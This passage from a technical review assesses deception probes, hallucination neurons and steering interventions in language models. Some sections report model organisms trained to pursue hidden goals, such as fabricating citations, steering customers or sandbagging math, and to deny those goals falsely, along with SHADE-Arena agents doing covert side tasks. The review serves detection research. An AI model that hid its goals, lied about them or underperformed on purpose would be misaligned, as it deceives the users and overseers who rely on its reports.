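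|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in short scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
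| Honest and deceptive answers, read at the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

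With separate prompts, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. With the shared prompt, the instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The model did not write the true response in character, but this mismatch alone does not seem to explain the drops. When the researchers put both responses after the assistant prompt instead, one response still followed a prompt it was not written under, yet the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991.

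### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Under the shared prompt, the true response is the less likely one and goes against the prompt. von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets to examine such properties:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, mostly answered wrongly, the false answer to the next question is always more likely than the true one.
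- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that her reply may or may not agree with that view. The true answer is 42.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a false one as "[11]". In other examples the brackets are the other way round.

On Llama, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on at least one of the three datasets, and all but one scored below 0.5 on the compliance dataset. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in that dataset, so a probe's AUROCs for truth and for compliance again add up to one. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032, which is equivalent to 0.968 for detecting compliance.

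The results on the Gemma models were similar but less uniform. For each model, two earlier probes stayed above 0.5 on all three tests. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt, so something other than these three properties must have caused the low score.

The new probe is trained on the same statements as the second probe in the table, plus questions with a forced answer. For example, the prompt includes the instruction "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, and "Yes" is labeled honest because it is correct. In these examples the true reply disobeys the instruction and is less likely than the false one. This is not the case for the ordinary statements, so neither compliance nor likelihood can predict the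 label across the whole training set.

Perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to produce them. The shared-prompt result is better evidence, although that test also sets truth against compliance and likelihood. An ablation study supports their explanation. Adding only forced-answer questions on the original two topics raised the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

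The new probe always averaged at least 0.900 on the role-play data across all three models, though some earlier probes beat it in particular tests. Its weakest results were for fictional characters. With the shared prompt, it scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a Harry Potter wizard.

### Whether role-play counts as lying

These scores depend on counting a falsehood told in character as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying relative to the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They checked this belief by sampling five answers to each question. They concede that role-play isn't a clear case of deception, but argue that false information can do a user the same harm whatever the reason for it.

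Natarajan and colleagues, by contrast, treat alarms about fiction and harmless role-play as errors, because developers monitor models to find worrying behaviour. A probe that scored 1.000 on the role-play data would flag every character who is a conspiracy theorist in a user's short story.

If a lie is instead a statement that the character disbelieves, a perfect detector should score 0.5 with separate prompts, because both the assistant and the character are sincere, and 0 with the shared prompt, because the true response is the insincere one. The "Did you lie?" probe's 0.171 on Gemma 4 with the shared prompt would then be a fairly good result. But the same probe scored 1.000 rather than 0.5 with separate prompts, so it doesn't seem to track the character's beliefs consistently either.

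### Deception without an instruction

Spontaneous deception avoids the most obvious confounder because no prompt asks for it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared it with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt described a scenario and stated a relevant fact. The instructed prompts also told the model to be honest or deceptive, while the others only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham labelled the instructed responses by their instruction and had a language model judge the spontaneous ones. The table gives the probes' AUROCs.

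| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception, but the probe trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception. The difference was much larger for classifiers that also identified the type of deception. Those trained on instructed responses correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

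Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels keep a probe from relying on details of the setting. A simpler explanation is that the instruction perfectly predicts the label in the instructed data, so a probe need not learn anything about the response. In the spontaneous data, a probe reading the last token of the prompt scored only 0.604, so a probe has to use the response to do better.

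Instructed and spontaneous deception seem to have something in common. The cosine similarity between their directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The study covers only one model, and the judge agreed with a human rater on 82% to 85% of a sample. The 0.918 figure comes from the best choice of token positions, so transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception would typically be worse.

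### One probe or several

If the wording of the instruction matters this much, probes trained with different instructions should differ. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma-2-9B while varying the prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

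They take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, independent of the content. But the result would be the same if the probes detected the instruction, because a probe that learns to recognise a prompt will depend on how the prompt is worded. Separating the two explanations would require cases where the model receives the instruction but doesn't adopt the intention.

They propose matching each probe to a type of deception. They wrote prompts for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on validation data, raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best type of probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

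The larger gain comes partly from selection, because the researchers chose each winner on the same data they used to score it. When they chose the winner on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial data written for each type, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Targeting appears to help, though the types overlap a good deal.

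The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. But reversing the standard probe's sign would have raised its score to 0.626, so much of the improvement came from correcting the probe's direction. Probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained far more usable information than the instruction-pair probes captured.

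### Larger and more varied training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained general probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In most of these conversations, an answer is false if it contradicts a well-known fact or something stated earlier, so no one has to guess what the model believes. Many end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?". The data include all four combinations of honest or deceptive first answers and honest or deceptive replies to the follow-up, so the word "yes" alone doesn't indicate the label. The researchers also balanced the length and the number of messages.

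One test of the probes used SHADE-Arena, where software agents carry out ordinary tasks and, in some runs, are also instructed to pursue a hidden side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 at picking out the steps that served the side task, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. Steps taken before the agent began the side task counted as harmless, even though the agent already had the instruction. A probe that detected only the instruction would give false alarms on those steps, so this is a better test than comparing instructed runs with honest ones.

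The hardest tests remove any clue in the text to whether the model is lying. The researchers used eight model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular trait. Each pursues a hidden goal, such as fabricating citations, and falsely denies it when asked. The same denial would be honest from a model without the goal. Probe AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three.

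In this test, a language model first sorted the responses into lies, honest denials and neither. The researchers then kept only the lies that a monitor of the tested model's written reasoning flagged, and only the honest denials that it did not flag. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes lies that the reasoning did not reveal and honest denials that looked suspicious. The AUROCs therefore apply to fairly clear cases and may be lower in ordinary use.

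The results contrast with those of *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), the source of seven of the eight models. Cooney tested detectors on 31 models that lied when prompted, and every detector improved as the models became more capable. On 13 model organisms, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues' broader training data and more complex probes may explain their better results, but the screening could also contribute.

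Asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as the probes. Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes. The probes may therefore be tracking the model's self-judgement on this task, as Lu's correctness directions did.

The lowest score, 0.63, came from a model trained to underperform on mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has that goal when asked about it. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which fits their account. But any low score could mean either that the probe missed a lie or that the model was not lying, and only independent evidence about what the model believes can show which.

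Another of the models steers paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaves normally with other users. The probe detected the model's false denials of this goal to business customers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). For denials to free-tier users, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of them at a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with these users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag these denials as lies, even though the model still had the goal.

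## Can the selection be trusted when hundreds of thousands of features are screened?

Deception probes combine a whole activation into one score, but some researchers search for the individual neurons behind a model's errors. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 348,160 neurons in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. A typical study has only a few thousand labelled answers. With so many more neurons than answers, some neurons will separate right answers from wrong ones by luck, and many of those that carry a real signal will be interchangeable.

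### How researchers find H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict its hallucinations. They call these hallucination-associated neurons, or H-Neurons.

An MLP block's output $h_t$ at token $t$ is a sum over its neurons. Neuron $j$ contributes $z_{j,t}\,w_j$, its activation times its own list of output weights. Its score, which the researchers call CETT, is the length of this contribution relative to the length of the block's whole output:

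$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert z_{j,t}\,w_j \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

A strongly active neuron with tiny output weights therefore gets a low score. The score ignores the sign of the activation, and every neuron's score rises if the block's total output shrinks. For each response, the researchers average the score over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens.

To collect examples, they sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, and excluded refusals. This gave 1,000 questions of each kind. The filter removes questions where whether an answer is right depends on chance in sampling.

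They then trained a sparse probe, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. If $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The positive examples are the answer tokens of hallucinated responses. The negative examples are the answer tokens of correct responses and the non-answer tokens of both kinds of response. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons left with positive weights, about 35 in Gemma 3 4B, are the H-Neurons.

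On balanced test sets, classifiers using H-Neurons were 70% to 84% accurate on TriviaQA across six models, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, they were 66% to 76% accurate. They also flagged answers about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, with 72% to 97% accuracy in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 43%, below the 51% for random neurons.

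The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, from before the training that turns them into assistants. In most models, that training changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. Gao and colleagues conclude that hallucination originates in pre-training. However, a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would probably also exist before assistant training, so finding the signal in the base models doesn't establish what it represents.

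### No question in both classes

After the filter, each question has only right answers or only wrong answers, so the training data cannot separate a property of the answer from a property of the question.

The filter also strengthens the link between difficulty and error. In the invented example from the start of this report, the model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time. If the attempts are independent, an easy question passes the filter as "all right" with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and a hard one passes as "all wrong" with probability $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$. The opposite outcomes almost never happen, so of 1,000 questions of each kind, about 349 easy ones and 28 hard ones remain, with no conflict cases among them. This raises the AUROC of the feature that tracked only difficulty from 0.81 to 1.

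The negative examples from other tokens partly guard against selecting neurons that respond to obscurity. A neuron that is active throughout a response about an obscure person will also be active on these examples, which counts against it. A neuron that responds to obscurity only at the answer would still pass the selection. The test sets drop the ten-sample filter but contain only one answer per question, so they cannot reveal such a neuron. The discarded questions could reveal it, because each has between one and nine right answers out of ten.

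### A replication with five diagnostics

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They used TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Among other changes, they kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones, and they counted refusals as wrong answers.

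They then ran five diagnostics, three of which test whether the probe could just as easily have selected other neurons. The table shows the results of those three for Gemma 3 4B, along with the probe's AUROC.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| Chosen neurons with a close substitute | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between resampled fits | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
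| Chosen neurons that a dense probe also ranks highly | 10% | 25% | 0% |

(The TriviaQA diagnostics come from a second run, which chose ten neurons instead of nine and had an AUROC of 0.820.)

Detection replicated, though weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say their margins on TriviaQA and BioASQ are larger than the original ones, but they compare two different quantities, the margin of AUROC over 0.5 and the margin of accuracy over that of random neurons.

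Of the 22 chosen neurons, 19 had a close substitute, meaning a neuron outside the chosen set whose scores correlate with the chosen neuron's at more than 0.7 in absolute value. The overlap row gives the average Jaccard similarity when the selection is repeated on five random resamples of the data. This is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For two sets of ten, 0.47 means that they share about six. That is far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons, but several of the chosen neurons would have been different with another sample of the same questions.

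### Why a sparse probe picks arbitrarily

Suppose neurons A and B always have identical scores and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all give the same predictions. The L1 penalty is also the same, because $|\theta_A| + |\theta_B| = 1$ in each case, so the objective favors neither neuron.

Real neurons are only nearly identical, so the probe tends to put the weight on whichever one fits the sample slightly better, and another sample can favor the other neuron. The choice also depends on scale. If B's scores are always twice A's, B needs only half the weight and incurs half the penalty, so the probe will choose B unless the researcher first rescales the neurons.

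An L2 penalty, which sums the squares of the weights, instead leads the probe to spread the weight over the whole group, because weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a penalty of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, while weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1. This explains the last row of the table. When many neurons share a signal, none of them ranks highly in a dense probe. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* found a similar disagreement on another task.

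That 2026 study of BERT, an early Google language model, ranked neurons one at a time by AUROC and compared the list with the neurons that an L1 probe selected. The two lists had little in common.

Arbitrary choice among interchangeable neurons also complicates the fifth diagnostic, which compares the neurons selected on different datasets. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The datasets could still share a mechanism. If ten pairs of interchangeable neurons carried the same signal in every dataset, and each fit picked one neuron at random from each pair, two fits would agree on only five neurons on average, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. The probes transferred better than the lists of neurons did. The TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, and the NQ-Open probe had 0.809 there, despite sharing no neurons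 with the BioASQ probe.

Transfer is much worse between different kinds of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-Neuron probes in six domains, including trivia, law, moral judgement and code vulnerabilities. Across five models, the mean AUROC was 0.783 when probes were tested in their own domain and 0.563 when they were tested in another. They infer that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, citing cases far below chance, such as 0.210 for a probe trained on code and tested on moral questions. But some of these tasks offer only two answers, so a tendency to favour one of them, such as yes, could also produce below-chance scores.

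### Random neurons as a comparison

If many neurons carry the signal, a probe on a large enough random set should detect errors too. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked neurons by the difference in means between hallucinated and truthful answers, scaled by their output weights. Probes on the top neurons, roughly 4,000 per model, had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 for Mistral, Qwen and Llama models. Probes on random sets of the same size did slightly better, averaging 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768.

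The ranking was still informative. The lowest-ranked neurons scored only 0.51 to 0.52. In sets of 4 to 256, the selected neurons beat random neurons from the same layers on TriviaQA in every model, and the advantage was largest for the smallest sets. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on medical questions, where selection helped mainly below about 50 neurons and 500 random neurons came within 0.007 of the best selected set.

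For their original random baseline, Gao and colleagues compared very small sets of neurons, where selection helps most. The neurons they selected are an efficient way to read the signal, but a comparison at that size can't show that the signal is confined to those neurons.

### Suppressing the chosen neurons

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) states that if certain neurons help to produce invented references, suppressing those neurons should make these hallucinations rarer, amplifying them should make the hallucinations more common, and suppressing the same number of random neurons should have no effect.

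Cavus and colleagues multiplied the activations of their chosen neurons by 0 or 2 and measured accuracy on 500 questions with five random seeds.

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Chosen neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Chosen neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Suppressing the neurons made both models less accurate, the opposite of what should happen if the neurons cause errors. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, so the results look more like mild damage than a way to move accuracy both up and down. The researchers did not test whether the models' general abilities suffered, which they call the most important follow-up.

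The design also makes the direction hard to interpret. The chosen set could include neurons with negative weights, which are more active on correct answers, and suppressing those might well cause errors. Accuracy also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so if suppression made the model refuse more often, accuracy could fall while hallucinations became rarer.

The paper reports significant effects "beyond random same-layer baselines", with p-values below 0.001 for Gemma and of 0.026 for MedGemma. But these p-values come from McNemar's test comparing suppression with the unchanged model. The test takes the questions whose result changed and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than the other. It therefore shows that suppression had an effect, but not that the effect was larger than that of suppressing random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of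 the 2.4 points lost, and the remaining point is five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from suppressing the chosen ones.

A suitable test would compare the chosen neurons with many random sets on the same questions. In a comparison of this kind by Vankadaru and colleagues, steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their scale and steering random ones changed it by 0.008, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of their 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for the selected neurons after correction, though several had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers. When Vaddi and Vaddi set H-Neurons to zero in three models, the hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316).

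The original interventions tested compliance instead. Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise, following a misleading text, abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the factor, although not steadily in every model. They conclude that H-Neurons drive a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

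The paper describes no random-neuron control for these tests, and a damaged model might also abandon correct answers more readily. The experiments don't measure whether suppression reduces ordinary factual errors. TriviaQA performance under suppression was a criterion for choosing the penalty $\lambda$, so it isn't independent evidence that suppression is harmless.

### Chance findings among many candidates

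If none of Gemma's 348,160 neurons were related to errors, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still yield about 17,400 "significant" neurons. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.00000014.

How impressive the luckiest neuron looks depends on the number of answers. With $n_1$ wrong and $n_0$ right answers, the AUROC of an irrelevant neuron varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

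$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to correctness has a standard deviation of 0.041 around 0.5. The best of 348,160 such neurons, if they were independent, would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 by chance, about 4.6 standard deviations above 0.5. With 1,000 answers of each kind, as in the H-Neurons data, the best would reach only about 0.56.

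Combining neurons that scored well by chance inflates the result further. In the smaller dataset, the top ten would have an average AUROC of about 0.67 by chance alone. If their scores are independent and follow bell curves, adding them up gives an AUROC of about 0.92 on the answers used to choose them and 0.5 on new ones. Cross-validating the final classifier doesn't solve this if the researcher chose the neurons using all the answers, because the choice has already used the test labels. The researcher has to repeat the selection inside each training split or test the chosen neurons on other data. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose neurons on one dataset and tested them on two others.

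The successful tests on new datasets make it unlikely that the H-Neurons results are due to luck. The tests do not address confounding, because a neuron that tracks question difficulty will also pass them on any dataset that mixes easy and hard questions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates these problems. The title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for multiple tests, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recreates this with a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, many activation components correlated with the reviewer's opinion at the 5% level. Correcting for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but a probe on the random network also predicted the opinion better than chance, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about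 the words.

The paper therefore recommends running the full analysis on a randomised network as a control. For H-Neurons, the random network would have to read the trained model's questions and answers, since it could not produce answers itself. If neurons selected from the random network detected errors nearly as well as those from the trained model, the signal would come mostly from the text. The paper also distinguishes estimation errors, which more data reduces, from cases where several explanations fit equally well. The interchangeable neurons are mainly the second kind of problem.

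### Decoy features

The Bonferroni correction is so strict that it can reject many real features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false finds. Its method, knockoffs, gives every feature a synthetic decoy. The decoys have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without using the labels.

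A sparse probe then receives the features and decoys together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its decoy, the feature's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. Let $N^-(t)$ be the number of features that score $-t$ or lower, and $N^+(t)$ the number that score $t$ or higher. Then $N^-(t)$ estimates how many of the features counted in $N^+(t)$ are useless. The method selects every feature that scores at least $\tau$, the smallest $t$ for which

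$$\frac{1 + N^-(t)}{N^+(t)} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences labelled as positive or negative film reviews. With $q = 0.1$, the method kept 129 of 512 latents. At most 11 latents can have had equally large negative scores, because 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above it. On average, about 13 or fewer of the 129 selected latents should be false finds.

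The 512 latents were the most active of 32,768, and narrowing the set made it possible to estimate their correlations. This step did not use the labels, so it does not favour latents that match them by chance, but it may have excluded rare latents that matter. The guarantee also assumes that the decoys imitate the features exactly. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian model, which fits poorly when a latent is zero on most inputs. A weak but real feature can also miss the threshold, so the paper goes too far in describing the 383 rejected latents as noise or spurious correlations.

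Close substitutes would limit the method's use for H-Neurons. If neurons A and B are nearly identical, A's decoy must correlate with B as strongly as A does, which makes the decoy nearly identical to A. The score is then close to zero, so the method may select neither neuron. This would avoid an arbitrary choice between them, and a researcher could test the group as a whole instead. Knockoffs guard against features with no association to the label. A neuron that tracks a confounder such as difficulty would still pass the test, because difficulty is associated with errors. Enkhbayar also notes that the selected latents need not have a causal role.

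### SAE latents from different training runs

SAE latents also vary with the autoencoder's random initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the latents of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set these weights. For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a close counterpart in the other run. An "error latent" found in one autoencoder might therefore be missing from another that is equally good.

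The usual test compares the directions that two latents add to the activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for example, counts a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7, and estimates how often each latent reappears over many seeds. But two latents can share a direction and be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compares what happens when each is removed. If $\delta$ is the change in the model's output after ablating a latent and $\delta'$ the change after ablating its match, the error is

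$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so a match that has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

Li tested this on two vision encoders, networks that turn images into activations, with five autoencoders in each of three settings. In those settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. Almost none passed in the controls, which included autoencoders with random directions and deliberately shuffled matches. In the 12% setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed despite matching well in both the directions they add and the inputs they respond to. Replacing a latent with a combination of several from the other autoencoder raised the totals only slightly.

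Doubling the autoencoder's width from 3,072 to 6,144 latents, at the same layer of the same encoder, also lowered the share of pairs that passed from 70% to 41%. The experiments involve no language model and no wrong answers, so these percentages may not apply to error latents, but the same test would work for them. A researcher could train a second autoencoder, find the match for a supposed error latent, and check whether ablating either one changes the same answers. A failure would suggest that the latent is specific to one training run. A latent that passed could still track question difficulty, since every autoencoder should easily find a stable property of the questions.

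## Does changing the chosen features change the errors?

A latent can reappear in every training run and still have no effect on the model's answers. To test for an effect, researchers change the latent while the model runs and see which answers change. They mainly use steering, ablation and interchange interventions, each of which tests something different.

### What each intervention tests

Steering tests whether pushing the activation along a direction can change the output. A strong push can take the activation outside the range that ordinary text produces, so its effect may not reflect what the model does without steering.

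Ablation tests whether the model depends on a feature for the inputs being tested. Setting the feature to zero may give it an abnormal value, so many researchers set it to its average over many texts instead. If ablation changes nothing, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may carry the same information.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a source prompt and copies part of its internal state into a run on a base prompt. If $P$ projects an activation onto the directions of interest, the base activation $x_b$ becomes

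$$x_b' = x_b - Px_b + Px_s$$

where $x_s$ is the source activation. Suppose the copied part records whether a price is above a minimum. Copying it from a prompt where the price is high enough into one where it is too low should turn a "no" into a "yes". The researcher predicts the new answer in advance, so the intervention tests what the feature means as well as whether it matters.

To judge whether an intervention corrects errors, we need to count both the wrong answers it fixes and the right answers it breaks, because even random guessing fixes some errors. If an intervention makes a model guess at random on a fraction $r$ of four-option questions, it fixes $r/4$ of the wrong answers and breaks $3r/4$ of the right ones.

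### No corrections in 42 settings

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters along directions that separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions. They added each direction at one layer, at the last token before the answer, with six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

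Roy and colleagues suggest that the directions may only correlate with error, or that the intervention may have been badly placed or scaled. The probes were weak, with best AUROCs ranging from 0.58 to 0.73, and the model's confidence in its output detected errors better in five of the seven models. The models may also have lacked many of the facts. The smallest answered only 13% of the questions correctly, and no direction can supply a fact a model has never stored. Simhi and colleagues did correct some errors by steering larger models, mostly on questions the models could answer under other conditions.

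A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. It stayed at zero even when the models sampled their answers at random, which should turn some wrong answers into right ones by luck, even without steering. A fault in the intervention or the scoring is therefore a serious possibility. Counting how many answers changed at all would help to rule it out.

### A near-perfect readout that could not fix errors

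In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the model's activations seemed to contain the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a patient's message described a hazard that required action. Physicians had labeled 400 messages, 144 as hazards. The model flagged 65 of the 144 (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers call this difference a gap between knowledge and action.

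The probe is weaker evidence of the model's knowledge than it appears. It classifies messages, not the model's answers, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where activations reflect little more than the words. Physicians also wrote 132 of the 144 hazard messages but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and real patients wrote the rest. Labeling every physician-written message a hazard would give an AUROC of 0.83, so the probe could partly be detecting who wrote the message. The scoring also exaggerated the model's failures, since a better program for parsing its replies raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%.

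The researchers tried several interventions on Qwen and on Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 hazard latents set to typical values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
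| Qwen: learned direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: learned direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

On Steerling, setting hazard concepts to zero, which switches them off, worked better than any other strength tested. But a model that misses hazards should benefit from strengthening those concepts. Random concepts did about as well, so the corrections probably came from general disruption of the model.

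Changing the SAE latents had no effect on the outputs, although 3,695 of the latents were significantly associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor, since they trained it on only 62,662 tokens and about 1,455 of its latents were active at a time. But passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder usually changes some outputs by itself, so the lack of any change may mean that the edit was not applied.

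The learned direction is the difference between the mean activations on detected and missed hazards. At strength 1, it had no advantage over a random direction. At strength 5, it corrected ten more hazards than it lost, while the random direction lost six more than it corrected. The learned direction therefore has some specific effect, though the researchers did not test a random direction at strength 10.

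This effect may simply come from the model raising alarms more often, much as steering in image models seemed to control whether the model answered yes. For hazardous messages, an answer is correct exactly when it raises an alarm. More false alarms on harmless messages would be evidence of such a shift, but the reported rates don't include them.

### Latents for correct and incorrect code

Tahimic and Cheng used different latents to predict errors than to steer the model. Gemma-2-2b wrote one program for each Python problem, which counted as correct if it passed three tests. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any code, and discarded latents active on more than 2% of a general text sample. They then searched all 26 layers, using half of the problems for selection.

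For prediction, they chose the latents with the highest t-statistics, calculated from nonzero activations only, because they expected activation strength to indicate confidence. For steering, they chose the latents with the highest separation scores, because they wanted latents that are active for one group and inactive for the other. The steering results therefore can't show whether the latents used for prediction cause errors. All of these latents also describe the problem, since the code had not been written yet.

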